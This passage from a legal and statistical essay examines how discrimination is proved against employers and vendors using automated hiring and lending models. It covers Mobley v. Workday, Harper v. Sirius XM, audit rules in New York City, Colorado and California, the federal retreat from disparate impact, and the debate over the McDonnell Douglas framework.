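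The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026. Workday opposed it on November 10 and moved to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three features built by two different companies, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

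Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But the declarations don't measure how often each outcome occurred, and most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the similarity shows little about whether a feature changed anyone's chances.

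A better comparison would use interview rates by age. Suppose that employers with a feature switched on interviewed 14% of younger applicants and 10% of those over forty, while employers without it interviewed 13% and 11%. The gap would be four points with the feature and two without it, which would suggest that the feature added two points. Employers that choose the feature may differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would be more convincing. The employers hold that data, if they recorded applicants' ages at all.

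Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. After nearly four years, the parties are still arguing over evidence for the first step of the disparate impact analysis.

### Harper v. Sirius XM

Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker from Detroit, sued the radio company Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan in August 2025. His complaint alleges that the company rejected him for all but one of about 150 jobs, and that it screened him with software from the vendor iCIMS. He says the software relied on information that can stand in for race, such as colleges and zip codes. He claims disparate impact and disparate treatment under Title VII, and intentional discrimination under Section 1981.

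Harper's case suits McDonnell Douglas better than Mobley's because Harper sued the employer. He applied for particular openings, and Sirius XM should know who got each job, so he can try to make a prima facie case for each application. Sirius XM could then answer that his score was low or that its recruiters preferred another candidate.

At step three, he would need much more evidence than his own rejections. If the software was race-blind, its scores would give him no comparators, so he would have to look for recruiters who advanced lower-scoring white applicants, or for records showing why the company kept inputs such as zip codes. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, evidence that Sirius XM knew the software harmed Black applicants would support disparate impact but not intent. His Section 1981 claim is even harder to prove, because Comcast requires him to show that race was a but-for cause.

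### A student lender's settlement

Regulators can obtain design records that private plaintiffs struggle to get. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced that the student lender Earnest Operations would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending models. Her office alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that one input, the cohort default rate, led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. This is the rate at which former students of an applicant's college default on their loans. The office also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card.

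The default rate resembles the college penalty in the blind model discussed earlier, which a regression on all the inputs could not detect. The office could identify the problem by examining the inputs themselves. The case for intent would have been weak because a college's default rate plausibly helps predict whether its graduates will repay, which gave Earnest an obvious reason other than race to use it. A disparate impact claim is a better fit because it depends on whether a college's average adds enough to what the lender already knows about the applicant to justify the harm.

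Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no judge examined the default rate or the company's reasons for using it. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them.

### Rules that ask for tests

Some regulators have written statistical testing into their rules. New York City requires selection-rate ratios, and Colorado has drafted a rule that would require insurers to run regressions. California requires no test but gives employers a reason to run one.

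| Rule | Test | Closest legal step |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection or scoring rates, without controls | Step one of disparate impact |
| Colorado, draft insurance testing rule of 2023 | Regression on estimated race with a few controls, then a test of suspect inputs | Steps one and two of disparate impact |
| California, employment rules of 2025 | None required, but evidence of testing counts for or against the employer | Any step |

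Since 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses.

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide the disparity that matters to applicants. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio is 48/52, or 92%. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are from group A, the impact ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 25%.

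The law sets no passing mark and does not require a significance test or controls. It also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so an audit would provide no evidence on Mobley's age and disability claims.

Enforcement has been weak. An employer that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, which accrue daily (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But in a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

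Colorado looks more closely at the insurer's reasons, which correspond to the employer's reasons in McDonnell Douglas. A 2021 state law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or models in ways that unfairly discriminate. An insurer violates it if a model's negative effect on a protected group exceeds what the underlying insurance risk reasonably accounts for. In 2023 the state's insurance division adopted governance rules for life insurers and published the separate draft on testing. Under the draft, insurers would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then regress approvals and premiums on estimated race, with controls such as age, sex, tobacco use and the amount of cover. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals would trigger further tests of the outside data.

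The draft's main strength is its short list of controls, because an insurer cannot make the gap disappear by controlling for every input to its own model. The follow-up test of suspect inputs is weaker. It is the coefficient-shift test that Huang and Hooker examined, and it can clear a proxy that a builder added on purpose. Errors in the estimates of race will usually shrink the measured gap, as they do when race is coded by hand.

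The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to any discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years.

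In a claim of intentional discrimination, an employer that found a penalty against one group and removed it would have evidence of good faith. One that found it and did nothing would have to explain why, though inaction alone would not prove that it wanted the result. Under the Mobley privilege ruling, employers can have lawyers run the tests to keep the results confidential, but they can hardly then use those results in their defence. Judge Beeler relied partly on the fact that Workday had not submitted its data to a regulator, so audits that a law requires may be harder to keep confidential.

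Mills reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The law should stop employers from blaming the software, but a plaintiff alleging disparate treatment still has to identify a person who intended the result.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In an executive order on April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, and told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules that impose it. The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency cited its guidance on algorithms in hiring to support him, and that the guidance was later deleted.

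The agencies followed the order at different speeds:

- **Employment.** In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of the month. The workers could still sue on their own.
- **Credit.** The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the theory from its rules on credit discrimination.
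- **Housing.** In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations.

In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed its own disparate impact regulations for recipients of federal funds. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate impact enforcement contradicts Title VII. That argument is difficult to make because Congress wrote the three steps of the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove them.

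Private plaintiffs therefore keep their claims but lose the help of the agencies' investigators. In housing, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015, so plaintiffs do not depend on the department's regulations. The credit statute is less explicit, so a change to the Bureau's rules would matter more.

### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about how evidence of a disparity relates to proof of intent, involving four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains that the district now runs a lottery for students whose test scores qualify, but students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores to enter it. A parents' group says the district designed the policy to admit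 more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students, while the district calls the lottery colour-blind.

The lower courts dismissed the suit because the schools still admitted Asian American students at higher rates than applicants overall. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy was intentional discrimination.

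The answer depends partly on the comparison. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 applicants belong to one group, which used to win 60 of 100 places and wins 45 under a new policy. The group's share of places is still above its 40% share of applicants, but it has lost a quarter of the places it won under the old policy. The parents argue that if a group's share of places is compared with its share of applicants, a government could "set specific racial targets, hit them, and avoid even an inquiry" into intent.

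A builder could do the same with a blind scoring model by choosing inputs and cut-offs until each group's share of those selected matched its share of applicants. A comparison with the applicant pool would then show no disparity. If the Court rules for the parents, plaintiffs could challenge such choices with evidence of why the builder made them, without first proving a group disparity. A ruling for the district would make that harder under the Constitution, which binds public bodies. Such a ruling should matter less under Title VII, where the Court has long held that favourable totals for a group do not excuse discrimination against one of its members.

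Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the case could also affect disparate impact law in employment. But the Court agreed to decide a question about evidence of intent, so it could resolve the case without ruling on whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are valid.

### Intent claims without disparate impact

The federal agencies still enforce the ban on disparate treatment, and after Ames they can do so on the same terms for majority-group plaintiffs as for others. Some recent audits found that language models favoured Black and female applicants. A white or male applicant who showed this by changing the name on his own application would still need evidence of intent, such as an employer's instruction to the model to favour other groups. An employer that adjusts scores by race to remove a disparity therefore now runs a greater risk, since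 Ricci already treats some such adjustments as disparate treatment and the government no longer presses employers to fix disparities.

For most rejected applicants, though, losing disparate impact would make intent harder to prove. Mobley had no evidence of Workday's motives when he sued, and few applicants would have any. His disparate impact claims survived, and through them the plaintiffs obtained an order for Workday's workforce reports and can still question its staff about how the tools work. If he could have claimed only intentional discrimination, the July 2024 order would have ended his federal case before discovery began. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* may give applicants another way to get evidence. Mills reports that the plaintiffs argue that AI scoring tools are subject to the federal law on consumer reports, which gives people a right to see and dispute what a reporting company holds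 about them.

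## The effort to abandon the framework, and the alternatives

If disparate impact claims disappeared, more plaintiffs would have to prove intent, and most of them would rely on the three steps of McDonnell Douglas. Two conservative Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, want the Court to reconsider those steps. Dropping the steps would probably help workers more than employers.

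### The case against the three steps

Stockton, California, fired its fire chief, Ronald Hittle, after he attended a church-sponsored leadership summit during working hours, according to SHRM's *Supreme Court Denies Review of Religious Bias Case*. He sued for religious discrimination. The city produced a 250-page report on his alleged misconduct, and the lower courts ruled for the city without a trial because Hittle had not shown that its reasons were a pretext. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, dissented and wrote that he would have used the case to decide whether the McDonnell Douglas framework "remains a workable and useful evidentiary tool".

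Three months later, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Marlean Ames, Thomas set out his argument at length in a concurring opinion that Gorsuch joined. He argued that the steps have no basis in Title VII or elsewhere in the law. The Court devised them in 1973 for trials before a judge, which were the norm under Title VII until Congress provided for juries in 1991. Lower courts later extended the steps to summary judgment, and Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court had never held that they belong there.

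That history is incomplete. Thomas cited Trans World Airlines v. Thurston (1985) as a Title VII case in which the Court had considered the steps at summary judgment and found them inapplicable, but Thurston was about age discrimination. In Young v. United Parcel Service (2015), a case under Title VII, which covers pregnancy discrimination, the Court adapted the steps for a pregnant driver whose employer had won at summary judgment, and revived her case.

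His objection to the wording of the steps is stronger. Under the federal rules, a judge may end a case before trial only if there is no genuine dispute about an important fact. In Burdine, however, the Court said the plaintiff must prove both her prima facie case and pretext by a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose a judge thinks it 40% likely that an employer's reason is false, but accepts that a reasonable jury could put the figure at 60%. A judge who took Burdine literally would end the case, but under the federal rules it would go to the jury.

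Thomas also argued that the steps leave out valid claims. Under the motivating-factor rule, an employer can violate Title VII even if its stated reason was one of its real reasons, so a plaintiff who fails to prove pretext may still deserve to win. The steps also apply only to circumstantial evidence, so judges have to decide whether each remark or email counts as direct or circumstantial. In most other civil cases, judges give both kinds equal weight and don't need to sort them. Thomas quoted judges who complained of confusion as early as 1979 and as recently as 2023. He added that lower courts are free to ignore the steps, because the Supreme Court has never required anyone to use them.

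Corbett (2025), in *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials*, predicts that without the three steps employers would win far fewer cases at summary judgment, and more cases would settle or go to trial. He sees the argument for abandoning the steps as part of a wider effort to remove requirements that judges have added to Title VII. In Muldrow v. City of St. Louis (2024), for example, a police officer challenged a transfer that left her rank and pay unchanged. The Supreme Court held that she had to show some harm from the transfer, but not significant harm. Corbett cautions that close attention to a statute's text does not always favour workers. In 2025, a retiree lost a disability claim because the Court read the statute as protecting only people who hold or want a job.

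### The case for keeping them

In Ames, the majority described the framework as a "sensible, orderly way to evaluate the evidence", quoting an earlier decision. The framework's main advantage is that the employer has to commit to a specific reason. In an ordinary civil case, a defendant can ask for summary judgment simply by pointing out that the plaintiff lacks evidence on an essential point. Without the steps, an employer that rejected a qualified applicant could say that she had no evidence of bias and not give its own reasons. Her lawyers could still question its managers before trial, but the employer would no longer lose the case for giving a vague answer.

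The inference behind step one, that an unexplained rejection is suspicious, is also reasonable. Few plaintiffs win on it alone, because employers almost always give a reason, but employers do so because they risk losing if they don't.

The steps also make cases more predictable. A lawyer deciding whether to accept a client can check the elements of step one and look up how courts have treated similar evidence of pretext. If a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find discrimination, the outcome depends more on what that judge thinks is reasonable.

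Courts have relied on the framework for half a century. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that they use it beyond Title VII, in cases about age, disability and housing discrimination and about retaliation under the family leave statute. Overruling it would unsettle precedents in all of these areas. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to reverse several Supreme Court decisions, it did not change the McDonnell Douglas framework. The Court is usually reluctant to overrule its readings of statutes, since Congress can change the statute if it disagrees. This argument for keeping precedent is weaker for a rule of proof than for a rule of conduct, because employers do not decide whom to hire based on who will carry the burden of proof.

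Judges could correct the wording problem without overruling anything by asking at each step whether a jury could find for the plaintiff. Many already do, and Thomas himself described how to make the change. The motivating-factor problem is harder, because step three asks whether the stated reason was false, and under Title VII the answer does not always decide the case. Courts can set the steps aside in such cases, but a plaintiff may lose if her lawyer does not ask them to.

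Justice Brett Kavanaugh took a middle position in 2008, when he was an appeals court judge in Washington. In Brady v. Office of the Sergeant at Arms, he called the prima facie case "a largely unnecessary sideshow" once an employer seeking summary judgment has given its reason. The employer must still explain itself, but judges there now usually skip step one and ask whether a jury could find that the reason was false and that the employer discriminated.

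### The petitions

The Supreme Court hears a case if four of its nine justices vote to take it. Since Hittle, it has refused at least five more petitions about the framework. SCOTUSblog's *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc* records one from December 2025, which challenged the use of the three steps at summary judgment against plaintiffs who lack direct evidence.

Julio Licinio, a former medical school dean in New York, challenged the framework more broadly. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns against the framework, his evidence of retaliation included suspicious timing and a university representative's admission about the reasons for his demotion. Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* reports that his petition argued the steps are unworkable and contrary to the text of Title VII. The Court denied the petition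 in January 2026 without asking the defendants to respond.

In May 2026 the Court declined to hear a petition on the framework's "continued viability", according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). It also turned down a petition from two former workers at an Arkansas steel plant, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Workers' Challenge To Racial Bias Claims Dismissal* (2026).

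Two more petitions were due before the justices on September 28, 2026. William Shelton, who had sued a public housing authority in Ohio, asked the Court to overrule McDonnell Douglas. Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2* quotes his fallback question, whether step three requires a plaintiff to disprove the employer's reason. A ruling for him on that question would remove the conflict with the motivating-factor rule and leave the rest of the framework in place. Emily Laughlin, in a disability case against Miami-Dade County, also asked the Court to end the framework, according to Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test*.

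Neither petition is likely to have succeeded. The Supreme Court's docket for *Emily Laughlin, Petitioner v. Miami-Dade County, Florida* (2026) listed no response from the county when the petition went to the justices, who rarely take a case without asking for one. Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports that in October the Court also declined to revisit the framework in the case of a Black career counselor fired by a veterans' services contractor. If the Court had just agreed to decide the same question in another case, it would normally have held the counselor's petition until it decided that case.

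A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on the merits, so the framework's future remains open. Some appeals courts have developed other ways to judge the evidence.

### A convincing mosaic, or a single question

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, is strict about comparators but lets plaintiffs avoid the three steps. In Smith v. Lockheed-Martin Corp. (2011), the company had fired a white supervisor for forwarding a racist joke. It had been more lenient with Black employees who forwarded racist jokes about white people, and managers had used a spreadsheet that listed each employee's race when deciding on discipline. The trial judge ruled for the company because the Black employees were not supervisors and so were not valid comparators. The Eleventh Circuit reversed, holding that a plaintiff can also reach a jury with "a convincing mosaic of circumstantial evidence"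 of intentional discrimination.

In the Eleventh Circuit, a plaintiff can reach trial without satisfying the McDonnell Douglas framework, as police detective Jacqueline Lewis did in Lewis v. City of Union City. In 2019 the full court held that her comparators were not similar enough to satisfy step one. Later that year, a panel of the same court sent her case to trial anyway because the evidence as a whole formed a "convincing mosaic." In 2023 the court explained that this phrase is only a metaphor for enough evidence to let a reasonable jury infer discrimination.

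The phrase "convincing mosaic" comes from a 1994 Seventh Circuit opinion by Judge Richard Posner. He listed several kinds of circumstantial evidence, including evidence, "whether or not rigorously statistical," that similar employees outside the plaintiff's group fared systematically better. A gap between groups that remains after regression adjustment fits that description. A plaintiff without a close comparator can lose at step one of the Eleventh Circuit's version of the framework, however strong her regression, but under the mosaic approach the judge has to weigh the regression with the other evidence.

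This matters most for someone rejected by a blind model, because the model's scores give her no comparator. She might still be able to show a disparity between groups, an input that fails the Input Accountability Test, and an email in which the builder discussed that input's effect on group B. Each item has an innocent explanation, but together they might persuade a jury.

In Ortiz v. Werner Enterprises (2016), the Seventh Circuit abandoned the phrase Posner had introduced, because judges had turned it into a separate legal test. Henry Ortiz, a Mexican American freight broker, said his supervisors had used ethnic slurs and had fired him for record-keeping practices that other brokers also followed. The trial judge sorted his evidence into "direct" and "indirect" groups, found each insufficient and ruled for the company. The Seventh Circuit reversed, telling judges to consider all the evidence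 together and ask whether a reasonable jury could conclude that ethnicity caused the dismissal. Plaintiffs there can still use McDonnell Douglas to organise their evidence.

A numerical example shows why sorting the evidence can change the result. Suppose a juror initially thinks discrimination is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. A supervisor's remark, a departure from company policy and an adjusted gap are each twice as likely if the employer discriminated as if it did not. Any one of them alone raises the probability only to 33%, so a judge who considered them separately would find each too weak. Together they multiply the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or 67%.

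The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A raw gap, an adjusted gap and an interaction term calculated from the same applications overlap heavily, so an expert who presents all three should not count them as three separate reasons to suspect the employer.

### When the stated reason is true

The motivating-factor rule fits a regression better than the pretext step does. In the hiring example, the second regression estimated that a certificate added 50 points to an applicant's pass rate and belonging to group A added 10. The employer can truthfully say it cared about certificates, so a plaintiff who had to show that this reason was a cover for discrimination would be contradicting her own regression. Under the motivating-factor rule, she can accept that the certificate mattered and use the 10-point gap as evidence that group membership mattered too.

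Several appeals courts do not apply McDonnell Douglas at summary judgment in motivating-factor cases. Quigg v. Thomas County School District (2016) involved a school superintendent in Georgia whose board members had talked about wanting a man in the administration. The Eleventh Circuit required only enough evidence for a jury to find that sex was a motivating factor.

The employer can then use the same figures to try to avoid damages by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Equal treatment would have let through only about one in four of the rejected B applicants without a certificate, so the employer could argue that it would probably have rejected any one of them even then. Under other assumptions, the figure rises to one in two. The evidence would then be evenly balanced, and the employer would fail because it carries the burden of proof.

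The motivating-factor rule does not cover age or Section 1981 claims, so plaintiffs bringing them would still have to prove but-for causation if the Court dropped McDonnell Douglas. They could use the regression only as part of that proof.

### When the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate

European law puts a heavier burden on employers than McDonnell Douglas, which leaves the burden of persuasion with the claimant throughout. Under EU directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010, the claimant must first prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination if there were no other explanation. The burden of persuasion then passes to the employer, which loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate.

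In theory, the difference decides only cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced, but in practice it matters whenever the employer has little evidence to offer. If a judge disbelieves the employer's reason and cannot tell what the real reason was, an American plaintiff may lose, as Hicks did, while a British claimant who has passed the first stage must win.

The first stage can be harder in Britain than step one is in the United States. In Madarassy v. Nomura International (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a claimant must show more than that she belongs to a different group and received worse treatment. Ifeanyi Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman, applied for more than thirty better jobs at Royal Mail and got none. He had no evidence about the race or qualifications of the people Royal Mail chose, and the UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2021. Derek Mobley would face the same objection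 if he had to rely only on his hundred rejections by employers using Workday.

Group statistics can be enough at the first stage, as the European Court of Justice held in the Danfoss case in 1989. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid men 6.85% more than women on average through individual supplements, and workers could not tell how these were calculated. The Court held that if a pay system is not transparent, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. She can show this without controlling for other factors. A rejected applicant in Europe could make a similar argument about an opaque scoring model, although Danfoss concerned pay and its reasoning might not extend to hiring.

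The European rule would also change which side loses when a regression may suffer from omitted-variable bias. Under Bazemore, an American employer has to do more than name a missing factor, but the plaintiff still loses if the jury remains undecided about whether that factor explains the gap. Once the burden has passed to a European employer, that doubt counts against the employer, which usually has the data to resolve it. In Meister (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can help establish a presumption of discrimination. An American plaintiff who cannot get an employer's records has no comparable presumption.

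### Which regressions depend on the steps

The three regressions in the hiring example follow the order of McDonnell Douglas, but most of their legal force comes from elsewhere.

| Part of the analysis | Where its legal force comes from | If the Court dropped the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Teamsters and Hazelwood for intent, Title VII's text for disparate impact | No change |
| Limiting the data to qualified applicants | Step one | Still sensible, but no longer tied to fixed elements |
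| Controlling for the stated reason | Step two, which makes the employer name it, and Bazemore | Harder if the employer stays vague |
| Interaction term | Title VII's ban on treating individuals worse because of a protected attribute | No change |
| Testing whether the reason predicts good work | The jury's freedom to disbelieve a witness | No change, but less central to the case |

Abandoning the framework would weaken the second regression the most. That regression estimates how much of the gap the employer's own reason explains, so it requires a reason specific enough to measure. Without step two, an employer could offer several vague reasons or none, and the experts would argue over which factors mattered, as they did in the Harvard case. An analyst would have to control for everything in the recruiters' instructions and the advertised requirements, which would increase the risk of including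 a tainted control.

The third regression would still be relevant if courts abandoned the framework, because the Supreme Court in Reeves based the inference of discrimination from a false explanation on general principles of evidence, not on McDonnell Douglas. The interaction term might become more useful, since a judge following Ortiz would not have to decide whether it proved pretext before letting a jury consider it.

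The Teamsters presumption, which lets group statistics help individual workers, is less secure. Like the three steps, it is a judge-made rule that Title VII does not spell out. If the Court dropped the steps for that reason, employers would probably ask it to drop the presumption too.
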